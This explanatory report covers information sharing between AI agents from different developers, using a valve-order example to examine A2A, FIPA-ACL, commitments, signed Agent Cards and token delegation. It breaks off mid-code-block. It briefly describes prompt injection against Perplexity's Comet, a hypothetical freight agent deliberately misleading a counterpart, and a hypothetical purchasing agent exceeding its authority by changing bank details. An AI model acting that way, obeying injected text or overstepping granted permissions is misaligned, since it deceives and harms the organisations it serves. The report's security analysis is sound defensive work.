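# Information sharing between AI agents from different developers

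## What happens when agents from different developers exchange information?

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it plan, use tools and act over several steps. Companies now connect agents built by different developers and run by different organisations, so that one agent can order goods from another, ask it for facts or take over what it has learned. When information passes between organisations this way, the sender can disclose something confidential, the receiver can act on something false, and after two or three relays nobody may be able to tell where a statement came from. Rules for the exchange have to address these problems together, because fixing one can make another worse. For example, a full record of who supplied which fact helps to trace errors, but it also shows competitors who a company's sources are.

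### Agents and the parties behind them

In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) explains that a chatbot drafts an email for its user, while an agent looks up the information, writes the email and sends it. An agent works in a loop, which is described in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of the Gradient Institute, a research body, for Australia's industry department. The model plans a step, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action such as a search or a payment, and the result returns to the model as input for the next step. A message from another agent enters the loop in the same way as a search result, so it can change what the agent does next, including what the agent pays for or sends out.

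Each agent has a developer, which builds the agent or its underlying model, and an operator, the organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for what it does. It also has a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts in a given exchange. One company can fill all these roles, but they are often divided between different parties. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, including those that businesses build with HubSpot's agent builder. The business fills in templates, HubSpot runs the platform, and OpenAI supplies the model. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the model. An operator may thus have only a partial view of its own agent, and it sees only the messages from a supplier's agent. The trust boundary is the line beyond which an operator can neither inspect nor control the other agent.

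Agents from different developers may still rely on the same family of models. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied use GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Two agents from rival companies may therefore make the same mistake for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Data and instructions in one text

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The surrounding software assembles that sequence from the operator's standing instructions, the principal's request, the conversation so far and any outside material, such as a web page, an email or another agent's reply. Special markers show where each part begins. But the markers are tokens too, and the model treats the parts differently only because developers trained it to, by rewarding it for following the operator's text and ignoring orders inside a document.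 This training works most of the time, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Ordinary software can restrict an agent's access to data in a way that messages to the agent can't override. *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) gives the example of a database that holds many people's emails. A developer adds a condition to every query that limits the results to the user's own records. No message can remove the condition, however it is worded, because the agent never handles it. A comparable restriction can't be placed inside the model, because the same computation reads the message and produces the next action.

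Prompt injection is text that an agent receives as data but follows as an instruction. Staufer and colleagues report that in 2025 security researchers found several weaknesses in Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, that let hostile text on a web page run as a command. The problem is harder when agents exchange messages, because an agent cannot ignore every request it receives. A supplier's agent might ask a buyer's agent to confirm the quantity or to state the buyer's highest price. Both requests have the same grammatical form, but the buyer's agent should answer only the first.

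### The valve order

These problems can arise together in a single order. For example, a manufacturer might run a purchasing agent from one developer, while its supplier runs a sales agent from a second and a freight company runs an agent from a third.

1. The purchasing agent requests 10,000 valves for delivery by 1 March. Its private instructions contain a maximum price of $14 a valve and the date on which the factory would have to stop without them, 8 March.
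2. The supplier's agent quotes $11. It adds that stock is tight, because a competitor of the manufacturer, which it names, has just ordered 6,000 of the same valves. It asks whether the delivery date is firm.
3. The purchasing agent replies that the factory stops on 8 March.
4. The supplier's agent asks the freight company's agent for a shipping date and receives the answer that the port is closed until 10 March.
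5. The supplier's agent writes to the purchasing agent that the port is closed until 10 March. It offers air freight, which brings the price to $13.80 a valve.
6. The purchasing agent accepts, since the price is below its maximum.

The leak in step 3 happened without an intruder. The purchasing agent answered a reasonable question to get the valves on time, and its answer gave the supplier a good idea of what a delay would cost. The supplier's agent had already leaked information in step 2, which harmed a competitor that wasn't part of the conversation.

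Now suppose the port had reopened on 27 February. The freight agent may have relied on an old notice, or the freight company may earn more from air cargo than sea cargo and have set up its agent to favor air. In either case, the purchasing agent receives the same sentence and pays $2.80 more per valve, or $28,000 more for the order.

In step 5, the supplier's agent repeated the news without mentioning that it came from the freight agent, so in the manufacturer's records the closure now looks like something the supplier had established. If the purchasing agent checks with a second supplier that uses the same freight company, it will get the same claim, and one unverified statement will look like two independent ones.

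Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, ran into this last problem when they moved three specialist agents of the company's internal assistant onto Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that lets agents from different vendors find each other, delegate tasks and return results. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an Eon engineer reports that A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. Eon would still choose A2A again. Because its agents all worked for one company, Eon could fix the gap on both sides of the connection. A manufacturer and a supplier would each have to fix its own side, and the two fixes would have to be compatible.

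### What agents pass to one another

The valve order contains only two of the four kinds of content that agents can exchange.

- Task data: what an agent needs in order to do the job, such as the quantity, the delivery address or a drawing of the valve.
- Claims: statements of fact that one agent passes to another, such as the news about the port.
- Lessons: what an agent has kept from earlier work for later use. They may be entries in a memory or skill files, which are written instructions for a type of task. The freight agent could share a note on how to fill in the customs form for a particular port.
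- Model updates: changes to a model's numerical parameters that result from training on one party's data. Several freight companies could train a common model to predict delays in this way while each keeps its shipment records to itself, a method known as federated learning.

The kinds of information agents exchange differ in how long an error lasts and who can notice it. A wrong quantity spoils one order, and the invoice shows it. A false claim about a port does damage until somebody checks the port. A bad lesson affects every later task in which an agent uses it, possibly long after everyone has forgotten where it came from. Skill files consist of instructions, so an agent cannot make them safe by treating them as data. A model update is a very long list of numbers, and no one can tell what the model has learned by reading it.

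Companies already offer services for sharing what agents record. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, from the directory APIs.io, lists one called emem, from Vortx AI. It is a shared memory in which one agent records an observation and another reads the original record instead of a summary. This prevents errors introduced by paraphrasing but doesn't correct observations that were wrong when first recorded.

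### Three tiers of governance

How much an operator can do about any of this depends on who governs the other agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, based on the least governance shared by any two agents in an interaction.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, sets their objectives and permissions, and controls the medium through which they communicate. The manufacturer's stock-keeping and purchasing agents would be an example, even if two developers built them. Errors can still cascade from one agent to the next, but the manufacturer can read the messages at both ends and switch off either agent to stop them.

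Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common set of rules, which they negotiate among themselves or adopt from a mediating party such as a marketplace. A single operator no longer controls every agent, so the manufacturer cannot change the permissions of the supplier's agent, correct its memory or look up why it asked about the delivery date. The manufacturer has only the access that the shared framework provides, and the other members have their own interests.

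Open environments have no central authority, so the operator also loses the party that could vouch for a counterpart or enforce a rule against it. Reid and colleagues treat distrust as the default, which means the operator has to contain and verify every interaction. Voluntary standards and public infrastructure can provide a minimum level of assurance, but only for participants who adopt them.

These losses make attribution, or establishing whose action caused an outcome, harder. If the manufacturer had lost the $28,000 between two of its own agents, it could trace the error through its own logs. In the valve order, it has a record of its exchange with the supplier, but it depends on the supplier and the freight company being willing to share their logs of the conversation between them.

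The order also doesn't quite fit the scheme. Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters a tier by deciding where to deploy. But the manufacturer decided only to deal with the supplier, perhaps on a marketplace with good rules. The supplier then consulted the freight agent, with which the manufacturer has no agreement, and the freight agent's claim determined the price. An operator can therefore end up relying on an ungoverned agent because of someone else's choice.

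### How common the exchange is

Announced support for A2A has grown quickly. Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) recounts that Google announced the standard in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. A year after the launch, the Linux Foundation reported more than 150 backers in *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations*. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) states that A2A runs in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, and that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services. In August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which has more than 250 members, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The foundation also hosts other projects, so its membership is little evidence of support for A2A.

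Counts of actual support are lower. A caption in Rijo's November 2026 article gives a figure of 5 out of 22 AI firms, but it does not name the firms or define what counts as use, so the figure is weak evidence. Staufer and colleagues found a similar share using a method that others can check. They reviewed public documentation up to the end of 2025 and found support for A2A in 6 of the 30 agents they studied. All six were business platforms. Twenty of the 30 supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard that connects an agent to tools and data sources.

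An agent that accepts work from strangers over A2A can publish an Agent Card, a file that states its skills, address and login requirements. In August 2026 the website veda.ng looked for these cards on 28 large consumer and business sites and found none. The directory *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* lists 421 providers that serve a card, and 258 of them pass its checks against version 1.0.0 of the standard. The two results are compatible because many of the directory's entries are specialist services that sell things like company data or small payments to other agents, whereas a large brand that publishes a card invites automated traffic it has spent years keeping out. Neither count covers private connections between business partners, where a valve order would most likely run.

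The best evidence on deliberate connections between agents is what companies tell researchers. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups, and concluded that as of mid-2026 organisations rarely connect agents to one another by design. Most of the companies had several agents that worked separately. This is hard to reconcile with the A2A project's claims of production use across supply chains. However, the consultations were few, and the project has an interest in looking successful. Some large firms probably run such connections, though most firms probably don't.

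Advertising offers a documented case similar to the valve order. EMARKETER's *Agentic ad buying takes shape as standards and expectations emerge* describes a pilot television campaign by the French company Pierre Fabre. Buying agents from one firm, Olyzon, dealt with selling agents from another, Swivel, using a protocol specific to advertising. But the technology chief of the advertising company Adform says that neither of the industry's two agent protocols runs at scale, according to Rijo (2026), in *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*.

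Consumers may be moving faster. Instinct is a personal agent with its own phone number, email address and cloud computer. Huxiu's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026) reports that it was still invitation-only at the end of September 2026 and that its user base was growing by 10 to 11 percent a day, but gives no source for the growth rate. That month, users began to post about agents messaging each other. Hylak reproduces two of these posts. In one, Aaron Via had asked an Instinct agent to get a Netflix code from his sister's Instinct agent. In the other, Luba Yudasina had told an Instinct agent to contact her boyfriend's agent and plan a surprise. If the surprise was for the boyfriend, his agent had to withhold information from its own principal.

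Two posts are anecdotes. In both, the same company operated the two agents, so there was no trust boundary between operators. But the agents acted for different people, which was enough to raise the question of what one agent may tell another. Reid and colleagues do not directly analyze exchanges between consumers' agents, so their tiers are of little use here.

Hylak argues that the usual protection, a fixed rule in the software around the model, stops working in conversations between agents. A roommate's agent may reasonably ask whether Hylak has bought dish soap lately. To answer, Hylak's agent needs access to the list of past orders, which also contains the most embarrassing thing Hylak ever bought. A rule about who can read the list cannot allow one question and block the other. Hylak expects that the model itself will have to learn which answers are socially acceptable. Protection would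 then depend on the model, which a cleverly worded message can sway. Hylak also thinks it would be safer to use several narrow agents, such as a therapy agent that has a great deal of information about its user but cannot message a colleague.

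## What do agent communication standards specify, and what do they leave out?

A communication standard gives agents from different developers the common message format they need to exchange anything. In the valve order, the standard determines how the purchasing agent finds the supplier's agent, sends it a request and learns that the quote is ready. A standard could also require the supplier's agent to state where its news about the port came from, but A2A does not. Computer scientists have disagreed since the 1990s about how much of a message's meaning a standard should fix.

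### Message types in the 1990s

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, dates from the early 1990s and separates a message's content from its type, which shows what the sender wants to do with that content. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, give the example of "the door is open", which an agent can state as information, request or promise to bring about. Similarly, "the valves are at the factory on 1 March" is a report when sent as information, an order when the manufacturer requests it, and a binding commitment when the supplier promises it. Software can tell the three apart by reading the type field, without interpreting the sentence.

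FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, tried to turn the idea into an industry standard. It was a non-profit association registered in Geneva, with 56 members from 17 countries in January 2000. Agent Communications Vault's *FIPA-ACL Specifications* lists the 22 message types in FIPA's language, FIPA-ACL, and the fields of a message. The types include "inform", "request" and others for inviting, making, accepting and rejecting proposals. The fields include the sender, the receiver, the conversation the message belongs to, the reply deadline and the "ontology", which is the vocabulary that defines the terms in the content.

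FIPA (2002), in its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, gives each type a formal meaning. For an "inform" with sender s, receiver r and statement φ, the definition has two parts:

- Precondition: B(s, φ) ∧ ¬B(s, Bif(r, φ) ∨ Uif(r, φ))
- Intended effect: B(r, φ)

B(s, φ) means the sender believes φ. Bif(r, φ) means the receiver either believes φ is true or believes it is false, and Uif(r, φ) means the receiver leans one way without being sure. In words, the sender must believe φ and must not think the receiver already has a view on it. The sender wants the receiver to come to believe φ, but the receiver does not have to.

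Suppose the freight agent says that the port is closed until 10 March. If it relied on an old notice, it believed the statement and complied with the standard. If it had seen a newer notice and sent the message anyway to favor air cargo, it broke the standard. The supplier's agent receives the same message in both cases. The definition also doesn't require evidence, so a sender that believes a statement for a poor reason complies as fully as one that has checked it.

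### From private beliefs to public commitments

The computer scientist Munindar Singh made the best-known objection to definitions of this kind. By the late 1990s, companies had used agent communication languages inside their own systems for years. But Singh (1998) pointed out in *Agent Communication Languages* that agents from different vendors, or even from different research projects, could not communicate.

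Singh traced part of the trouble to the use of mental states. A standard is of little use unless somebody can test compliance, and a test of FIPA's condition must establish what the sender believes. A developer can do this for its own agent if the agent stores its beliefs in a table, but not for a competitor's agent, which may have no such table. *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* concludes that belief-based definitions do not suit most applications, because there is no uniform way to determine the beliefs and intentions of independently built agents. The objection is at least as strong for agents built on language models. A language model has no list of beliefs to inspect, and if a tester asks what it believes, the answer is another message that would itself need to be checked.

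Singh's alternative defines a message by the public commitment it creates. A commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition that the debtor must fulfil and a social setting, such as a marketplace, whose rules apply. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) also sets out what the parties can do with a commitment. For example, the debtor can fulfil or cancel it, and the creditor can release the debtor from it. If the supplier's agent promises 10,000 valves by 1 March, the supplier is the debtor and the manufacturer is the creditor. The delivery note shows whether the supplier kept the promise, regardless of what its agent believed.

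An "inform" can work the same way if the sender commits to the truth of the statement. If the port was open, the freight company has broken its commitment, whether its agent used an old notice or deliberately misled the supplier. *Communication languages for multiagent systems* applies this approach to an existing library of message types by replacing the mental states in the message definitions with social ones.

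Commitments mostly help after something has gone wrong. They establish who owes the manufacturer an explanation for the extra $28,000, but they do little to help the purchasing agent decide, before it pays, whether to believe the news.

### A record of what the parties agreed

A commitment is public only if the parties can later show what they agreed. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, describe the records this would require, using the example of an airline whose agent books stranded passengers into three competing hotels. In their design, Talea, a deal consists of three signed records: an offer, an acceptance and a confirmation. The acceptance identifies the exact version of the offer by a fingerprint computed from its content, and the confirmation identifies the acceptance the same way. In the valve order, this would prevent anyone from presenting an acceptance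 of the $11 quote as an acceptance of the $13.80 one.

A signature shows who made a statement, but it doesn't show that the money or the goods exist. Eberhardt and Habiba therefore place a gateway, a piece of software outside the agent's control, between the agent and the record. Let B be the buyer's budget, C the amount it has already committed, R the set of reservations still open and E(o) the most that offer o could cost. The gateway lets the agent accept only if

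C + Σ E(r) + E(o) ≤ B,

where the sum covers every reservation r in R. Suppose the manufacturer has a budget of $200,000, has committed $40,000 and has $10,000 in open reservations. The valves at $13.80 cost $138,000, which brings the total to $188,000, so the gateway allows the purchase. It must check the budget and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise a second agent could pass the same check with a $30,000 order at the same moment, and the manufacturer would have promised $218,000. The seller's gateway makes a matching check on its stock before it confirms.

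The study found that confidentiality limits how widely the parties can share such a record. Each hotel may see only its own dealings with the airline, so only the airline can put the three deals together. For a hotel, the shared record amounts to an exchange of signed messages with one customer. Talea stores its records on the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. The protocol supports signatures and references to exact content but cannot restrict who reads an individual record.

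The evidence for the design is limited. Its messaging part ran in a test environment with a single operator, and its gateways exist only as a specification. Eberhardt and Habiba do not claim that a shared record works better than well-kept separate ones. They specify an experiment to test this but have not run it.

### The valve order in A2A

A2A specifies in detail how work passes between agents, but very little about what their statements mean. Version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). It treats the other agent as opaque, so a client never sees that agent's tools, memory or plans. The standard's four main objects are the Agent Card, the task, the message and the artifact.

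The purchasing agent starts with the supplier's Agent Card. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, it can get the card from a fixed location on the supplier's website, from a directory or from its own settings. The card can list several addresses in order of preference, and the supplier may sign it to make forgeries easier to detect.

The purchasing agent then sends a message. This one is in JSON, a common text format for data:

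```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "valves-001",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {"text": "Please quote for 10,000 valves by 1 March."},
      {"data": {"quantity": 10000, "deadline": "2027-03-01"}}
    ]
  }
}
```

The role shows only that the message goes from the client, which asks for work, to the server, which does it. The message doesn't have to be written by a human. The parts contain the content, here once as a sentence and once as structured data. A part can also hold a file or a link. A2A defines the names "messageId", "role" and "parts", but the two companies have to choose the names inside "data", including "deadline".

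FIPA-ACL would have marked the purchasing agent's message as a call for proposals. A2A has no field for the type of message, so the supplier's agent has to work out from the text whether it has received a question, an order or a promise. Language models are good at this, which may be why A2A can do without message types. But the interpretation depends on the wording and the model, and the purchasing agent has no record of how the supplier's agent understood the message.

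The supplier's agent could answer a simple question with a single message, but for a quote it opens a task with an identifier and a state. The task begins as "submitted" and becomes "working". When the supplier's agent asks whether the delivery date is firm, it changes the state to "input required", and the purchasing agent replies with a message that includes the task's identifier. If the supplier's agent needs a login or a person's approval, the state becomes "auth required". The task ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected" and then accepts no more messages.

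The purchasing agent revealed the factory's stopping date while the task was in the "input required" state. Questions from the supplier are normal in this state, but the state doesn't show whether the supplier needs the answers to fill the order. An agent that assumes the order can't proceed until it answers every such question will disclose more than it should.

To get a shipping date, the supplier's agent acts as a client and opens a separate task with the freight agent. The manufacturer does not see this task. An A2A message can list the identifiers of related tasks, but each server shows its tasks only to callers with permission. The freight agent's server would therefore normally refuse to show the manufacturer the task, even if the supplier passed on its identifier.

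The finished quote comes back as an artifact, the object that holds a task's output. The A2A specification advises developers to return results as artifacts and forbids them to rely on messages to deliver critical information. Which messages stay in the task's history depends on the server, and a client that loses its connection can miss some. If the supplier's agent reports the news about the port in a progress message and puts only the price in the artifact, the task's record may contain the $13.80 quote without the claim that raised it. The manufacturer would then have a copy of the claim only if its own software had saved one.

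A completed task shows that the supplier's agent has finished its work, but it isn't a contract. Eberhardt and Habiba point out that a successful check of an offer does not establish that the parties later accepted the same version, or that the agent had the authority to accept it.

### MCP, ACP and ANP

MCP connects an agent to tools and data rather than to other agents. The supplier's agent might look up its stock through MCP and send the result to the purchasing agent through A2A. The two standards therefore complement each other, and Ghumare notes that the same server often uses both.

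IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) was closer to a rival to A2A, and merged into it in August 2025. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, a separate standard for purchases, has the same initials and still appears in Eberhardt and Habiba's survey of current protocols. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source project, was not part of the merger. It identifies agents by decentralised identifiers, which do not depend on a single registry, and lets two agents negotiate the format of their exchange in natural language. This gives agents with no prior contact more freedom, but it leaves even more of the meaning for the models on each side to work out.

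### What A2A requires and what it leaves open

A2A 1.0's requirements mostly cover the connection and access to tasks. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, which defines the version 1 objects, has no field for a statement's reliability, origin or permitted use.

| Matter | A2A 1.0 | Left to operators or extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Mandatory in production | Choice of settings |
| Authentication | The server must check the credentials on every request | Choice of login method |
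| Access to tasks | The server must check every operation | Who may see which task |
| Limits on reuse | No field | Contracts or an extension |
| Confidence | No field | An extension |
| Evidence | No field | An extension |
| Source of a claim | No field | An extension or the text itself |

Under the access rules, a server must check a caller's permission before it runs any query that might leak whether a task exists, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains. This stops a competitor from guessing task identifiers to find out whether the manufacturer has an open order. But these checks would not have prevented the leak in step 2 of the valve order, because the supplier's agent had written the competitor's name into the manufacturer's own task, which the manufacturer was allowed to read.

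Authentication can establish which account sent a request, but not whether the agent may commit its company to $138,000. The A2A specification also requires implementations to sanitise content to prevent injection attacks. This works for attacks on databases, where software can neutralise certain characters, but prompt injection can consist of ordinary sentences, so a filter may have nothing to recognise.

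A2A offers two ways to add the missing information. Messages, parts and artifacts each have a metadata field, where a sender can write anything that fits the format. Companies can also agree on an extension, which gives the entries in that field fixed names and meanings. An agent lists its extensions on its Agent Card, and a client specifies which ones to use when it sends a request.

The A2A specification illustrates this with a citation extension, which lets an agent attach the title, authors, address and relevant passage of each source to a research summary. A similar extension could record the port notice behind a claim. Eon built its own extension to carry sources between its agents. However, if a client requests a version of an extension that an agent doesn't support, the specification recommends that the agent ignore the extension and continue without it. The purchasing agent could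 ask for sources and receive a price quote without any.

An agent can mark an extension as required, but this binds only its clients. For example, AP2, a payment standard, advises merchants' agents to require its extension, so that a customer's agent must be able to pay through it. In the valve order, the purchasing agent is the client and has no equivalent way to require evidence from the supplier. It can only refuse the quote or go elsewhere. Guidance from the A2A Project adds that agents should not require an extension that only adds data, and gives cryptographically signed messages as an example of something an agent might properly require.

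### One field, two meanings

Even a complete record can mislead if the two sides interpret it differently. The message above contains the entry "deadline": "2027-03-01". To the manufacturer, this means the valves must reach the factory by that day. The supplier's developer may have built its agent to treat a deadline as the day the goods leave the warehouse. If the journey takes nine days, the valves arrive on 10 March, two days after the factory stops. Both agents processed the entry without an error, and each company can show that it met the deadline as it understood it.

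The date is also slightly ambiguous. If the factory is in Chicago and the supplier is in Shanghai, 1 March ends 14 hours earlier for the supplier. A2A requires its own timestamps to use Coordinated Universal Time, but the rule does not cover dates that companies put in their own data.

Older software would have failed on an unfamiliar field, which at least alerts a programmer. A language model will usually infer a plausible meaning and continue. This makes it easier to connect two agents for the first time, because nobody has to write a translation between their formats. It also makes misunderstandings harder to notice, because each model guesses separately and neither has to report its guess. An agent could ask the other what a field such as "deadline" means, but only if it recognises that the meaning is unclear.

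With an agreed vocabulary, agents don't have to guess what a term means. The companies could replace "deadline" with "delivery deadline" and define it as the latest time, in Coordinated Universal Time, at which the goods arrive at the buyer's named address. International trade already uses agreed terms like this. Under DAP (delivered at place), the seller's duty to deliver ends at the destination, while under FCA (free carrier) it ends when the seller hands the goods to the carrier. FIPA's ontology field served the same purpose by naming the vocabulary a message used.

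Eberhardt and Habiba build such a vocabulary into each offer. A versioned profile defines the units, prices, rounding and conditional charges, and amounts of money are whole numbers of the smallest unit, so $13.80 becomes 1380 cents. The profile alone doesn't settle what happens when a deadline passes. In their design, each offer states the time by which the seller must decide, and the clock of the organisation making the decision determines when that time has passed. The buyer cannot treat silence after the deadline as a refusal, because a confirmation may be on its way. It must keep the money reserved until it receives the seller's signed record that the offer is closed. This prevents the buyer from spending the same money twice, but a failed connection can block part of its budget for as long as the failure lasts.

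Companies could publish a vocabulary as an A2A extension. Any change that breaks compatibility would then need a new identifier, and agents are not allowed to fall back to an older version automatically, so the two sides could not end up using different definitions without noticing. Checking the entries is harder. The *Extension Manifest Convention*, a research proposal, notes that A2A does not prescribe how an outside validator should interpret an extension's parameters, and suggests that every extension publish a machine-readable description of its format. Software could then confirm that a deadline is a date, but developers on both sides would still have to read and follow the same definition of whether that date refers to dispatch or arrival.

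Shared vocabularies also have a practical limit. Chopra and Singh found that broad standard meanings rarely fit an application well, so developers add further meanings and leave them undocumented. For instance, a general definition of "delivery" may not cover partial shipments. The supplier's developer then decides how to treat them, and another developer's agent may again interpret the term differently.

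### How much should a standard require?

In 1998, Singh described how a standard has to be the same for everyone, while different trades need their own dialects. A2A's designers faced the same tension and used extensions to allow both.

This variety is part of the case for keeping the core small. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes how Twilio, a communications company, uses an extension to announce how quickly its voice agents respond. That information helps in choosing an agent for a phone call but is irrelevant to an order for valves. Likewise, an agent that converts dollars into euros has little need to attach a history of each figure. Every compulsory field also adds work for developers, and a standard offers little protection if few of them adopt it.

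Requiring agents to provide evidence can also do harm. A supplier may have good reasons not to tell customers which freight company it uses. A language model that has to enter a confidence level will enter one whether or not it has checked anything. A confidence of 0.9 may mean different things coming from the freight agent and the supplier's agent, for the same reason that "deadline" may. A receiver that treats the number as evidence could be worse off than one that receives an empty field.

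FIPA gave every message type a precise meaning, which A2A's designers did without. Singh's complaint was that nobody could check whether an agent met FIPA's conditions. This is a stronger argument against a compulsory confidence field than against a compulsory source field, because the manufacturer can follow up a reference to a port notice but can't inspect how sure the freight agent was. FIPA's experience therefore doesn't clearly support keeping the core small.

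The argument for compulsory fields is that voluntary ones will often be missing when they matter. A freight company that steers customers toward air cargo has no reason to attach the latest port notice. Relaying information makes omissions more likely, because the evidence reaches the manufacturer only if the supplier's agent also supports the extension and passes the entry on. Large companies also have an interest in this. A draft submitted to the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, proposes finer permissions in A2A and a way to trace an interaction's entire history for audits. Anyone can submit such a draft, so it is evidence that some engineers see the need but doesn't establish that the industry agrees.

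The better option is probably a small core standard, with evidence required for particular kinds of exchange. The AP2 payment extension already works this way. A2A has no payment fields, but a merchant can require them. Similarly, a marketplace for industrial parts could require senders to state, for any claim that changes a price or a date, whether they observed the fact themselves or received it from someone else, and when it was observed. Senders could leave out the names of their business partners to protect them.

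Under this rule, the supplier's agent would have had to mark the port closure as second-hand and give the date of the notice. The purchasing agent could then have looked for a newer notice before agreeing to pay an extra $28,000. A dishonest sender could still enter a false date. A2A gives a client no way to require these entries, so the marketplace would have to enforce the rule through its membership terms, or buyers' agents would have to reject quotes that omit them.

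## How does an agent know whom the other agent speaks for?

A marketplace can enforce a rule about evidence only if it knows which member is behind each agent. Before a buyer's agent discloses anything or accepts a quote, it also has to establish which agent it is dealing with, whom that agent acts for, and what that agent is allowed to do in this task. The answers change from one step of the valve order to the next.

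| Question | What the supplier's agent needs to know about its caller | What the freight agent needs to know about its caller |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | The manufacturer's purchasing agent | The supplier's sales agent |
| For whom does it act? | The manufacturer | The supplier, which is serving the manufacturer |
| What may it do in this task? | Request a quote and place one order for 10,000 valves | Ask for a shipping date, but not book freight |

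Businesses often address only the first question, by giving software a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that gives its purchasing agent an existing service account with broad rights. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders beyond its authority, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details, all of which the account's permissions allowed. Bradshaw blames overly broad permissions, credentials that lasted too long and the lack of a named person responsible for the agent.

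Proving what an agent may do can leak information. The manufacturer could give its agent a signed document authorizing it to spend up to $14 a valve, but showing this to the supplier would reveal the maximum price. It would be safer for the agent to prove only that it may spend the agreed total of $138,000, and only when it accepts the quote.

### What a signed Agent Card proves

The purchasing agent fetches the supplier's Agent Card before it has any reason to trust the card. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an agent-building framework, someone who altered or replaced the card could direct the purchasing agent to another address, remove a login requirement or advertise skills the real agent doesn't have.

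A digital signature makes such changes detectable. The supplier has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone can look up.

1. The supplier's software puts the card into a canonical form, with its entries in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that the same card always produces the same text.
2. It computes a hash of the text, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes.
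3. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the fingerprint. It attaches the signature to the card, along with the name of the key and an address where others can find the public key.
4. The purchasing agent computes the fingerprint of the card it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

In the Agentic AI Foundation's demonstration of this process, tampering with the card changes the fingerprint, so the original signature would no longer match.

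A successful check proves that the card is unaltered and that the holder of the private key signed it, but not that the key belongs to the supplier. A forger can write a new card, sign it with their own private key and give the address of the matching public key. The purchasing agent therefore must decide beforehand which keys to accept, such as those on the web domain named in the manufacturer's contract. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that operators need a policy for revoked keys and cards. In AG2's software, developers must switch on signing and checking separately.

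Even when checked with the right key, a signature doesn't show that an agent is competent, honest or uncompromised. The supplier can sign a card that exaggerates its agent's skills. If an attacker later takes control of the agent, the card and its signature stay the same. The signature also doesn't cover the agent's later messages, so the news about the port would need its own signature.

AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity systems for agents, places the whole card inside a signed credential called an Agent Badge. The agent's identifier can come from a login system its operator already uses, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID. Another company can check the badge without having dealt with the operator before. But AGNTCY notes that the check establishes only where the badge came from, so the company must still decide whether to trust the badge's issuer.

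### Eon's missing field

The receiving agent also needs to know who is asking, which is the gap in A2A that Eon's engineers ran into. At Eon, the correct answer can depend on the person asking; for example, teams and regions can define "active customer" differently. If a question arrives without the asker's identity, the agent may answer a slightly different question from the one that person meant.

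Eon put the user's identity in A2A's context identifier, a field that groups related work. The identifier has the form `ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}`. The receiving agent extracts the user and session, then reads Eon's data catalogue with that user's access token, so the answer includes only what the user's role allows.

In the account for the Agentic AI Foundation, the engineer warns that this works only because Eon owns both ends. A2A 1.0 advises clients not to send their own context identifier unless they understand how the server will process it. A supplier's server might treat the manufacturer's entry as a random label and ignore the name in it. It might also copy an employee's name into logs that the manufacturer can't see or delete.

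A dedicated field would solve the formatting problem, but any caller that can write to it can enter someone else's name. When the agents belong to different companies, the receiver needs a credential it can check.

### Authority over two hops

That credential is often a token, a digital pass that a server issues to a program. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account, uses them. A token can specify its subject (the party on whose authority the program acts), its audience (the service that should accept it), the permitted actions and an expiry time. Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them.

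The valve order has two hops because the manufacturer's agent calls the supplier's agent, which then calls the freight agent. Trent's *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (2026) compares ways to carry a user's identity across two hops. It mainly discusses agents that reach a company's tools through a gateway, but the supplier faces similar choices.

- **Service identity.** The supplier's agent calls the freight agent in the supplier's name. This is the easiest to set up, but the freight company's log doesn't mention the manufacturer, and the call carries all the permissions of the supplier's account. Trent gives the example of an agent that can export 50,000 customer records because its service account can.
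- **Token passthrough.** The supplier's agent forwards the token it received from the manufacturer. That token was meant for the supplier. If it is a bearer token, the freight agent could present it to the supplier and order valves in the manufacturer's name. MCP's specification treats this method as bad practice.
- **Token exchange.** The supplier's agent trades the manufacturer's token for a new one that works only at the freight company and only for this shipping date. The new token can name the manufacturer alone, which hides the supplier's agent from the record, or it can name both.

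Trent recommends an exchange that keeps both names, so that investigators can later establish who acted and on whose authority. A simplified token for the second hop might contain:

```json
{
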